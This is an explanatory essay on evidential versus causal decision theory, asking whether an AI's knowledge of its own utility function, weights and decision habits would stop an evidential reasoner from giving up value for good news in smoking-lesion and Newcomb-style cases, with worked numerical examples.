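# Does reliable self-knowledge make evidential reasoning safe for an AI?

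## Evidential reasoning and the problem of spurious correlation

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the act with the largest total. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over how those probabilities should depend on the act. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given the news that the agent performs the act, while CDT counts only what the act would bring about. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes this as the difference between improving the world you find yourself in and giving yourself good news about it.

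Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory usually agree, because most acts that are evidence of a good outcome also help cause it. They disagree when an act and an outcome share a cause but the act has no effect on the outcome. The correlation is then spurious, and an agent that acts on it may give up something it wants merely to get evidence of a good outcome. An old defence of EDT holds that this problem disappears once the agent knows its own desires and dispositions, and an AI might seem well placed to know them.

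### The two formulas

Take two acts, A and B, and a state K that either holds or does not. Write u(A, K) for the utility of doing A when K holds. The evidential value of A is

V(A) = P(K | A) × u(A, K) + P(not-K | A) × u(A, not-K)

where P(K | A), the probability of K given A, is P(K and A) divided by P(A). If the act has no influence on K, the causal value of A is

U(A) = P(K) × u(A, K) + P(not-K) × u(A, not-K)

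The formulas for B are the same, with B in place of A. The letters follow Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated an act's news value from its efficacy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). The two lines use the same utilities, so the dispute is only over whether to weight them by P(K | A) or by P(K). *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) also locates the dispute there.

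If the act does influence K, a CDT agent replaces P(K) with a causal probability, roughly how likely K would be if the agent did A. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing an exam if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she did not, while failing is worth -8 if she studied and -2 if she did not. The expected utility of studying is therefore 0.1, and that of not studying is -0.6. Because studying causes the increase in her chances, the causal and evidential rules give the same figures, and she studies.

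### A smoking case in numbers

In the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies promoted the alternative explanation that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The explanation was false, but philosophers used its structure for the standard objection to EDT, usually replacing the gene with a brain lesion.

A simple version of the problem involves only a desire to smoke, which half of all people have. Among people with the desire, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Some harm strikes 80% of people with the desire and 10% of those without it, at the same rates whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +10 and the harm is worth -100. An agent knows all this but not whether it has the desire.

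An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about whether it has the desire. Half the population smokes, and nine in ten smokers have the desire, so the chance of harm given smoking is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Only one in ten abstainers has the desire, so the chance of harm given abstaining is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The expected value of smoking is 10 - 73 = -63 and that of abstaining is -17, so the agent abstains. A CDT agent uses the overall chance of harm, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, for both options. It gets -35 for smoking and -45 for abstaining, so it smokes. Smoking would be 10 ahead whatever the overall chance of harm, because the agent subtracts the same expected harm from both options.

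Now suppose the EDT agent learns that it has the desire. Its chance of harm is then 0.8 whatever it does, so it smokes, because smoking has an expected utility of -70 and abstaining has one of -80.

| Agent | Chance of harm if it smokes | Chance of harm if it abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, desire unknown | 0.73 | 0.17 | -63 | -17 | abstains |
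| CDT, desire unknown | 0.45 | 0.45 | -35 | -45 | smokes |
| EDT, knows it has the desire | 0.80 | 0.80 | -70 | -80 | smokes |
| EDT, knows it lacks the desire | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | -10 | smokes |

(The last row assumes that smoking is still worth 10 to someone who has no desire for it, which is a little odd. The oddity matters later.)

The first row looks strange beside the last two. The agent would smoke if it learned that it had the desire, and also if it learned that it lacked the desire, yet it abstains as long as it does not know. It gives up 10 units of pleasure and gains only a more optimistic estimate of its health. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981) calls this "an irrational policy of managing the news". The same problem arises in cases that don't involve smoking. In *An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025), a gene causes a horrible death and also inclines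 people towards one flavour of ice cream, and an EDT agent takes the other flavour however much worse it tastes.

What changed between the first row and the third has a name. A fact T *screens off* an act from a state when, given T, learning the act no longer changes the probability of the state:

P(K | A and T) = P(K | T)

In the smoking case, people with the desire to smoke have a 0.8 chance of harm whether or not they smoke, and people without it have a 0.1 chance either way. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the notion of screening off from Hans Reichenbach and adds that there must be a correlation to begin with. There is one here, since learning that someone smokes raises the chance of harm from 0.45 to 0.73 if nothing else is known about them. Weatherson gives the example of a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that the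 suspect was at the scene, but the fingerprints add nothing once the detective knows that the suspect was there.

Residual evidence is the difference that an act still makes to the probability of the hidden state after the agent has taken its self-knowledge into account. It is 0.73 - 0.17 = 0.56 for the agent that knows nothing about its desire and zero for the agent that knows. Having the desire does not help by itself. Many agents in the first row have it and still abstain, because EDT uses only what the agent has conditioned on.

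### Newcomb's problem

Nearly everyone agrees that the smoker should ignore the correlation, but people disagree about Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, crediting the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

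Suppose the agent thinks the prediction is 95% likely to be right. The evidential formula gives taking one box a value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both a value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an EDT agent takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the money is either there or not. If p is its probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it takes both.

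In Newcomb's problem, too, the act and the hidden fact have a common cause: the agent's earlier state, which the predictor examined, leads to both the choice and what is in the opaque box. But one-boxers taunt two-boxers, usually with "Why ain'cha rich?", because nearly all one-boxers walk away with a million. Two-boxers answer that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it. They add, using Schwarz's comparison, that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but this is no reason to fly business class. The taunt doesn't work in the smoking case. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a smoker with cancer who is asked "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" can reply that the lesion isn't the smoker's fault.

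In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% chose one. Lewis, a firm two-boxer, granted that many philosophers who disagreed with him understood the issues very well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis's charge against EDT but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong case to prove it with, because other theories recommend one-boxing without treating good news as a reason to act. Under one of them, functional decision theory, the agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. The predictor's forecast depends on that same procedure, so on this theory the agent has some control over the forecast. Taking one box therefore doesn't show that an agent is acting for the sake of good news.

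The philosopher Ellery Eells, the main proponent of the defence from self-knowledge, argued that it also applies to Newcomb's problem. Once an agent has reflected on its own beliefs and desires, he argued, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the boxes, so an EDT agent would take both. Eells considered this a success, but people who favour EDT because one-boxers get the million will consider it a drawback.

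### Four things to know about oneself

"Self-knowledge" covers several things, and an agent can have one of them without the others.

An agent's *preferences* are what it wants and how much. In the smoking case, the agent needs to know nothing else about itself, because the desire to smoke is the only thing that connects the act with the harm. Knowing its preferences is not enough in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers both prefer more money to less. An agent that discovers only that it likes money therefore learns nothing about what is in the box.

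A predictor who scans brains would presumably look for a *disposition*, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul Horwich objected to Eells on roughly this ground. Someone may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. She may also doubt that she maximises expected utility, in which case her choice can still give her evidence about the prediction.

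The agent's *present intention* is what it is inclined to do partway through thinking. A habitual smoker can sincerely intend to refuse the next cigarette but lose that intention before someone offers it, while the disposition to smoke remains.

The last kind of self-knowledge is knowledge of the coming act itself. P(K | A) has P(A) as its denominator, so if an agent is certain it will do B instead of A, P(A) is zero and the agent cannot calculate V(A) by the ordinary definition. Isaac Levi concluded that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating, because deliberation crowds out prediction. James Joyce disagreed and held that a deliberating agent may sensibly assign probabilities to anything, including its own acts.

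Defenders of EDT have relied on more than one of these. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) presents Eells as arguing from the agent's beliefs and desires, but then attributes the screening off, for both Eells and Richard Jeffrey, to the agent's ability to anticipate its own choice. These are different requirements, and the second looks harder to meet. At least for people, we can't assume that even the first is met. Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* that people are imperfectly reliable about their own credences, utilities and available acts.

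### What "safe" means

An evidential reasoner is safe, in the narrow sense used here, if it does not give up anything to get good news about facts it cannot affect, and if nobody can exploit it by offering such news. It might give up cash or another benefit, like the 10 units that the abstaining agent forgoes.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case without a mysterious predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes in his cell, green for heads and red for tails, and it matches the coin with probability 0.9. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. After each decision, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red. Now he sees red. If he does not pay, his probability of torture is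 0.9. If he pays, his own earlier payment may have produced this red light, so the light is weaker evidence about the coin, and the probability is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. An EDT agent that fears torture enough will pay, although the coin landed before the first light flashed. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the arithmetic depends on a disputed view of what people learn from evidence when they have lost track of the time. John's knowledge of his own disposition does not protect him here, because the calculation relies on it.

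Safety in this sense doesn't depend on whether the agent's goals are good. An AI with terrible goals could be safe in this way, and that would probably make it more effective at pursuing them. The smoking case and John's coin are better tests of this safety than Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether one-boxers give up the $1,000 only for good news.

### An AI that knows its own utility function

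The suggestion that an AI might escape the smoking problem comes from *Exploiting EDT*, a short post by Benya Fallenstein (November 2014). Fallenstein was looking for a good argument against EDT and was unhappy with the usual one. An AI system, Fallenstein wrote, "would know its own utility function", and so would know whether it valued smoking, or whatever goal stood in for smoking. If it updated on that fact, it would behave correctly. Fallenstein called this an AI-centric version of the "tickle defense", philosophers' name for the reply that a smoker can feel the craving and so already has the bad news that smoking would otherwise reveal.

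To compute the value of smoking with the numbers above, the agent has to enter +10 for it. If the +10 is there because of the desire, the agent's own calculation contains the answer to the question it was unsure about. An agent that can read that entry and treats it as evidence moves from the first row of the table to the third.

Others have had much the same doubt about the case. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat Eells's complaint that it is contrived to make agents choose while unsure of their own desires. They add that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so there would be no correlation to worry about. The 90% and 10% figures must come from people who choose in some other way, and the agent must not know that it differs from them. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the problem. *When to take one box, when to take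 two* comes close to that advice when it suggests that someone who can sense the tickle is not in a real smoking-lesion situation.

That is a good reason to distrust the smoking case as a refutation of EDT, but a much weaker reason to trust an EDT agent. An agent in the first row's situation would still abstain, and whether an AI could end up in that situation depends on how people build it. An AI could use a utility function without knowing what it is, like the robots in Abram Demski's later post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*.

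Fallenstein did not conclude that EDT was fine for machines. The remark about utility functions takes up two sentences and leads to a case that Fallenstein found "much more convincing", in which a researcher with access to an agent's source code extracts $100,000,000 from it by e-mail. Fallenstein first called this a way to "money-pump" EDT agents and then, after a comment from Daniel Dewey, a way to get them "to pay you for managing the news for them". The agent in that case may know its utility function exactly, but the researcher has predicted whether it will pay.

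## The tickle defence and its premises

Fallenstein's remark about utility functions uses one step of a longer argument, which Ellery Eells published in an article in 1981 and a book in 1982. The full argument depends on the agent's knowledge of what it wants, on how the hidden state influences the act, and on what the agent believes about that influence.

Eells was a two-boxer who wanted to keep EDT. Other two-boxers had rejected the evidential formula and started to build causal notions into expected utility. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells argued that the evidential formula already gives the same advice as CDT.

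### From tickle to metatickle

An ordinary tickle is something the agent can notice that reliably indicates the hidden state. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) gives an example in which an agent's left little finger tickles if the million is in the opaque box and does not if the box is empty. Once the agent has noticed whether its finger tickles, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent takes both boxes.

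Most agents feel no such tickle. A gene might make people smoke more without giving them a craving they could recognise, and predictors do not cause telltale sensations. Eells therefore looked for a sign that every rational agent has. Something in the agent must connect the hidden state with the choice, or a predictor would have no basis for its prediction. Eells thought that in a rational agent this connection has to run through its beliefs and desires, because it bases its choices on them. A proposition R that describes the agent's current credences and utilities, called the metatickle, can then play the role of a tickle. Huttegger adds that we can expect the agent to have access to R, because nobody can follow a decision theory without supplying the credences and utilities that go into its formula.

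R includes the agent's belief about how closely a choice is linked to the prediction, as well as motives such as a craving or a liking for money. One-boxers and two-boxers may differ in that belief.

Richard Jeffrey gave a version of the argument that does not rely on a hidden common cause. It focuses on the agent's credences and utilities at the end of deliberation, because the agent acts on those. Huttegger compares them to a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the question at hand. Huttegger also objects that Eells's basic argument leaves open where R comes from. An agent's credences can change while it deliberates, so the ones it started with may not be the ones that lead to the act.

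### The argument step by step

With K for the hidden state, the defence runs as follows.

1. K influences the act only by influencing the agent's beliefs and desires, R.
2. The agent believes that K works in this way.
3. The agent knows R.
4. So, for the agent, the act is no further evidence about K, and EDT agrees with CDT.

The conclusion takes two lines of algebra. If K makes no difference to the act once R is fixed, then P(A | K and R) = P(A | R). By Bayes' theorem,

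P(K | A and R) = P(A | K and R) × P(K | R) / P(A | R) = P(K | R)

which is the condition for R to screen off the act from K. The evidential formula then weights each utility by P(K | R), whichever act the agent is considering, and a CDT agent that knew R would use the same weights.

The agent only needs the chance of K to be the same for both acts, as the chance of harm was for the smoker that knew about its desire. The agent does not have to find out whether K holds. In his book, Eells also assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once one knows whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986).

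Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision, and Causality* (2014), uses a similar argument for smoking-type cases and names its assumptions. *Mental causation* is the assumption that the bad event leads to the tempting act only through the agent's current desires and beliefs. *Transparency* is the assumption that the agent already knows enough about those desires and beliefs to learn nothing more about them from the act. This does not require the agent to have a complete description of its mind.

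The second step, about what the agent believes, matters because EDT uses only the agent's own probabilities. An agent that wrongly believes K affects its choices only through R will not treat its act as evidence about K. It will therefore give up nothing to get good news, although its estimate of K may be poor. An agent whose choices depend on R alone, but which doubts this, can still treat its act as evidence about K and give something up for good news. So a false belief can keep an agent safe in the narrow sense, at least until the agent looks at the record of its own choices.

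### The condition in a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the smoking case with a gene, arrows run from the gene to the desire, from the desire to the act, and from the gene to the harm. No arrow runs from the act to the harm, but the two are still correlated because a path connects them through the desire and the gene. Statisticians call this a back-door path because it leaves the act against the direction of an arrow. Learning the value of the desire blocks the path.

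In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), a CDT agent evaluates an act as if the arrows leading into it were cut, which removes every back-door path. An EDT agent leaves the arrows in place and conditions on the act together with everything it has observed. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, seeing whether the million is there blocks the path through the prediction, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. Eells proposes blocking the path at the other end, inside the agent.

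In general, the agent's knowledge must block every back-door path between its act and the state. This condition is demanding in Newcomb's problem. MacDermott and colleagues represent the agent's decision rule as a separate node in the graph, with one arrow to the act and another towards the predictor's method. To block that path, the agent must know whatever feature of its decision-making the predictor relied on. Two agents with the same credences and utilities could follow different rules, one evidential and one causal, and a predictor who could tell the rules apart would know something not included in R.

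The defence can fail even if K affects the act only through the desire. Suppose that half of all people have a gene and that half, independently, have picked up a habit from living among smokers. Either one produces a desire to smoke, and people with neither have no desire and never smoke. Among people with the desire, those with the habit smoke 90% of the time and those without it 50% of the time, because the habit also affects smoking directly. The gene affects smoking only through the desire, as the first step of the argument requires.

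| What the agent knows | Chance of the gene if it smokes | Chance of the gene if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about its desire | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| that it has the desire | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| that it has both the desire and the habit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that knows nothing about its desire to smoke should treat smoking as bad news. Once it learns that it has the desire, smoking becomes good news, because it suggests that the habit, and perhaps not the gene, produced the desire. The spurious correlation is about as large as before but has the opposite sign. An EDT agent that feared having the gene might now smoke for reassurance, even if smoking made it somewhat worse off. Knowing only about the desire replaces one error with another, and the agent must also know about the habit to avoid both.

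Eells's rational agent has no such habit. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, states the assumption in the stronger form the defence needs: a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation. Knowing R is therefore enough if nothing else influences the act, or if the only other influence is noise unrelated to the hidden state or the agent's desires.

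### Partly rational agents

Lewis replied to the defence in the same 1981 paper in which he accused EDT of managing the news. He granted that the defence shows that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge. But a partly rational agent can face one, because something besides its beliefs and desires may influence its choices (so mental causation fails), or it may be unable to tell before it acts how strong its beliefs and desires are (so transparency fails). Lewis thought that decision theory should cover what such an agent ought to do.

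Eells could not easily dismiss this, because his book presents decision theory as applying to ignorant and inexperienced deliberators as much as to experts. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, also quotes a later remark in which Eells agreed that a decision theory should preferably work for less sophisticated agents.

Huttegger answers Lewis by pointing out that CDT also makes heavy demands. A CDT agent has to know, or at least have credences about, what causes what, and real agents often get this wrong. Huttegger thinks a fair comparison should use the best version of each theory. That seems right for deciding which theory is correct, but Lewis's question is closer to that of someone deciding whether to trust a particular machine, which may not be an ideal agent. In the smoking case, a CDT agent ignores the correlation even if it knows nothing about its own desires.

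Self-knowledge may be less demanding than it sounds. Huttegger cites Robert Stalnaker's observation that it is hard to see how anyone could act on beliefs without having access to them. This access need not be conscious, because if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs. For an AI, transparency therefore requires only that information about its desires enter the calculation that produces its choice. The system need not describe those desires in words, and an accurate description would not help if the calculation ignored it.

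More critics soon followed, including Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in *Where the Tickle Defence Goes Wrong* (1983), and Paul Horwich in 1985. Horwich objected that someone may not know how her beliefs and desires produce her choice. This challenges the agent's belief about how K works, so it applies even if the agent has identified all its credences and utilities correctly. A small doubt can be enough to make an EDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its choice has no further connection with the prediction, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor tracked the choice perfectly through something the agent can't see in itself. Taking one box then gains 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 in expected value, which is more than the $1,000 the agent leaves behind.

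Ahmed accepts the defence only for smoking-type cases. His counterexample is a prisoners' dilemma in which Alice and Bob can each take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. Alice may reasonably think that Bob resembles her in how he reasons, or in how he carries out decisions, as well as in what he wants. Their choices then remain partly correlated even when she knows her own desires. A slight correlation is enough, since leaving the money has the higher evidential value as soon as she thinks it more than 50.05% likely that Bob will do what she does. Ahmed thinks she should leave it. He is arguing against Eells's hope that EDT and CDT always agree, and he doesn't see their disagreement here as a problem for EDT.

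### Slips between choice and act

Everything so far has treated choosing an act and performing it as the same thing. Armendt separates them, using a case that Jeffrey credits to Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves 4 years, and if both stay silent, each serves 1. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 10. Confessing therefore shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other one does. But each prisoner might choose one act and perform the other, and whatever causes one prisoner to slip in this way tends to make the other slip too.

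Suppose a prisoner knows that it has decided to confess and is nearly sure that its twin has decided the same. If it learned that it had confessed, it would conclude that both of them probably had, for a sentence of about 4 years. If it learned that it had stayed silent, it would conclude that it had slipped and failed to carry out its decision. If the twin also slips in nine out of ten such cases, the expected sentence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years, so an EDT agent prefers to stay silent. Knowing more about its beliefs and desires would not change this preference, because they do not cause the slip.

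Armendt asks what would have to be true of slips for the defence to survive, and suggests a condition called symmetric fallibility. Given R and the state K, the agent must be as likely to choose not-A and slip into A as it is to choose A and slip into not-A:

P(A and choose not-A and R and K) = P(not-A and choose A and R and K)

The same must hold for not-K. Within each state, slips into A are then as frequent as slips out of it, so the agent performs A as often as it chooses A. If choosing A is no evidence about K, then performing A is no evidence about K either. The prisoners' case violates the condition, because when the twin confesses, a slip into confessing is more likely than a slip out of it.

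Armendt quotes Eells and Sober's reply that an agent has no use for a theory of rational choice if it believes its act will match the hidden state whatever it decides. They add that when slips are only partly correlated with the state, EDT goes wrong only to the degree that such a theory didn't apply in the first place. Armendt answers that correlated slips can leave an act far from inevitable, and that an agent who can nearly always do what it decides has every reason to decide well.

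The prisoner's arithmetic supports Armendt. The figure of 1.9 years doesn't depend on how often slips happen. Even if slips were one in a million, silence would still indicate a slip, because a prisoner that is sure of its decision has no other explanation for staying silent. More complete self-knowledge therefore makes the problem worse in this case, since a prisoner that was unsure what it would decide would attribute its silence to an ordinary decision and hardly consider slips.

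Sobel doubts that the case is realistic for people. A stroke or a dose of truth serum might stop someone from carrying out a decision, but it is hard to believe that such a thing would happen to both prisoners or to neither. Two copies of one program running on the same faulty machine would fit the case better.

### When the best act depends on the state

In his own objection, Sobel grants every step of Eells's argument except the last. He imagines sitting in a cinema, wanting popcorn but nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is some left. In the example, Sobel is suggestible, and he is almost certain that he will go for popcorn only if the signal has influenced him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going. Sobel thinks he should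 plainly stay in his seat.

Suppose that reflection eventually removes the evidential link between going and popcorn, as Eells claimed it would. By then the agent has noticed that it is inclined to go and has taken this as a sign that there is popcorn. It ends up nearly certain that there is popcorn whether it goes or stays, so it goes. To illustrate Sobel's rankings with numbers, suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and -10 if there is none, while staying is worth -5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. Going is then better if the chance of popcorn is above 0.4. The agent stays if the link disappears while it still thinks the chance is 5%, but if the link disappears after its confidence has risen to 95%, it goes and finds no popcorn.

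This can't happen in the smoking case or in Newcomb's problem, because one act is better in both states whatever the final probability. Sobel suspects that philosophers tried the tickle defence only because they concentrated on problems of that kind. His case does depend, though, on the agent being partly ignorant of itself. An agent that could tell that a calculation, and not a flash on the screen, had made it want to go would have no reason to become more confident about the popcorn. To tell this, it would have to know where its inclination came from as well as that it had one.

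### Acting with integrity

Huttegger's answer to the critics is to say which agents the defence covers. An agent acts with *integrity* if its choice rests only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it regards as correct. For such an agent, Huttegger argues, R can eventually contain everything that the act would reveal, and an EDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. (Brian Skyrms had shown that an evidential deliberator could get stuck in indecision before reaching that point, and Huttegger's model of deliberation avoids this.)

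An agent without integrity believes that hidden factors also affect what it chooses. It may think that the predictor knows more about how it makes decisions than the agent does. Huttegger sees nothing irrational in that belief, but thinks it puts the agent in the odd position of having to regard its own choice partly as an observer would, as a sign of something going on inside it. EDT may then recommend taking one box. The same hidden factors can affect a CDT agent. It still evaluates the acts without treating them as signs, but it can't be sure that its evaluation determines its choice, and Huttegger remarks that it "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

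Huttegger compares this with Frank Ramsey's stronger view that an agent's present choice is never evidence, for that agent, about the past. If Ramsey was right, nobody could choose an act for the good news it would give them about a prediction already made. Huttegger claims only that the choice stops being such evidence when the agent acts with integrity.

Assuming integrity comes close to assuming what the defence was supposed to prove. If an agent knows R as fully as possible and its act still gives it new evidence, Huttegger concludes that the agent does not see itself as acting with integrity. So the condition can't reassure anyone who doubts that a given agent meets it. It does identify what to look for, namely any influence on the choice other than credences, utilities and the decision rule. But it doesn't cover van Fraassen's prisoners, who could choose with perfect integrity and still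 slip.

### Integrity in a trained system

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step, called sampling, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The system's behaviour can therefore depend on the random draw, the exact wording of the request and habits from its training. Integrity, taken literally, would rule out all of these influences. The causal graph gives a less demanding test, because an extra influence matters only if it leaves a path open between the act and the hidden state.

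Sampling is usually harmless by this test. A random draw that is independent of the hidden state makes the act less predictable without making it evidence of anything. Sampling becomes a problem if someone who sets up the choice knows the draw in advance, or if another copy of the system uses the same draw. The system is then in much the same position as van Fraassen's prisoners.

A system does not act with integrity if it takes one box under one wording and both boxes under another when the same money is at stake. But it can see the wording. Suppose the person who filled the boxes also wrote the request, and phrased it differently depending on what was inside. The wording is then evidence about the contents, and an EDT agent that takes this evidence into account has already blocked the path between the contents and its choice that runs through the wording. But the system may not know *why*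 the wording affects its choice, which is probably a result of its training.

Habits from training are the hardest of the three to deal with, since the system can't simply observe them and other people may know them well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that others can copy or inspect an AI's code or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer could run a model a thousand times on similar choices and fill the boxes according to the results. The model might know exactly how much it values money and still not know that it takes one box 97% of the time. Its weights then influence both its act and the contents of the boxes, and knowing its utilities does not block that path. Reading the developer's test results would block it without any introspection, if the developer relied only on those results.

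One could defend mental causation by counting habits as desires. Eells describes credences and utilities as more or less theoretical quantities that underlie and explain an agent's choices. If the agent's preferences are consistent enough, one can work out credences and utilities that fit them. On that view, a habit of taking one box might be part of what the system wants, and only its beliefs and desires would cause its choice. But a system whose choice changes with the wording of the problem has no single ranking of the two acts for the utilities to fit. If its preferences are consistent, transparency becomes the problem, because the system would have to know what it tends to choose across many situations, which is much harder than reading a utility function written into its code.

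## How accurate the self-knowledge must be

Eells's argument does not require an agent to have perfect self-knowledge. As Armendt states the premise, a rational agent only has to be "fully-enough aware" of its beliefs, desires and deliberation. Real cases of screening off are often approximate too. In Weatherson's example from the 2008 US presidential election, Massachusetts voters were much more likely than Alabama voters to choose Barack Obama, but pro-choice voters in the two states chose him at roughly the same rate. Once you know that a voter is pro-choice, knowing their state adds very little evidence about their vote. An EDT agent can likewise tolerate a little residual evidence, and the amount it can tolerate depends on what it has at stake.

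The smoking case can show how much error in self-knowledge is tolerable. The smoking figures in this section are illustrative and calculated from invented numbers.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose the agent has an inner report of whether it has the desire to smoke. The report is right with probability q, and its errors don't depend on whether the agent smokes. As before, half of all people have the desire, which raises the chance of smoking from 10% to 90% and the chance of harm from 10% to 80%.

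It is easiest to work with odds, the probability that the agent has the desire divided by the probability that it does not. These start at 1. A report of the desire multiplies them by q/(1 - q), which we can call r. Smoking multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and abstaining divides them by 9. Because the report's errors are independent of the act, the agent can simply multiply these factors together:

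P(desire | report and smoking) = 9r / (9r + 1)

P(desire | report and abstaining) = r / (r + 9)

Having the desire raises the chance of harm by 0.7, so the residual evidence is 0.7 times the difference between these two probabilities.

| Accuracy of the report (q) | Chance of the desire if it smokes | Chance of the desire if it abstains | Residual evidence | EDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
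| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.56 | abstains |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.34 | abstains |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.058 | smokes |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.006 | smokes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | smokes |

The table assumes that the agent reports having the desire. If it reports lacking the desire, the probabilities differ but the residual evidence is the same, because the example's numbers are symmetrical.

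The agent abstains whenever the residual evidence times the harm exceeds the benefit of smoking. The harm is 100 and the benefit is 10, so it abstains if the residual evidence is above 0.1. Solving for q shows that the report must be about 98.2% accurate for the agent to smoke. The residual evidence shrinks smoothly as the report improves, but the loss stays at 10 units until the report reaches that accuracy. An agent with a 97% accurate report therefore loses as much as one that knows nothing about itself.

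EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so q is the accuracy the agent *believes* its report has. An agent with excellent introspection can still abstain because it doubts its introspection. Suppose it is 90% sure that its report is infallible but thinks there is a 10% chance that the report is no better than a coin toss. It should treat the report as 95% accurate. That leaves residual evidence of 0.22, so the agent abstains.

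A second report can help, but it adds nothing if it merely repeats the first one's errors. If two reports are each 90% accurate, make independent errors and agree, the figure falls to 0.069 and the agent smokes. They disagree 18% of the time, and then they cancel out and the figure returns to 0.56.

### Raising the stakes

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, so the threshold is also 0.1. If the benefit stays at 10 and the harm grows, the agent needs a more accurate report.

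| Size of the harm | Accuracy needed | Errors the agent can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 98.2% | 1 in 54 |
| 1,000 | 99.84% | 1 in 614 |
| 10,000 | 99.984% | 1 in 6,214 |

If the harm is below about 18, the agent smokes even without any self-knowledge. Once the harm is large, if it becomes ten times larger, the report can be wrong only about a tenth as often. The last row has the same ratio of stakes as Newcomb's problem, a thousand to one. No accuracy below 100% is enough for all stakes, which matters if whoever sets the stakes wants to exploit the agent.

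An EDT agent may not want a better report, either. In the original case, it expects -17 if it stays ignorant and abstains, but an average of -35 if it learns the truth about its desire and smokes. It would give up as much as 18 units to avoid finding out. In a similar exercise by Schwarz, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the closed box unless the agent pays £100,000. An EDT agent would pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. So we can't assume that an EDT agent would improve its self-knowledge if it had the chance, even though doing so would stop it from managing the news.

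### Comparing the report with the act

A 99% accurate report was good enough when people acted on their desire 90% of the time. Suppose instead that 99% of people with the desire smoke and 1% of people without it do. A report of the desire multiplies the odds of having it by 99, and abstaining divides them by 99. An agent with such a report therefore returns to a 50% chance of having the desire if it imagines abstaining, but is almost certain it has the desire if it imagines smoking. The residual evidence is 0.35, about the same as when the report and the act were both 90% reliable.

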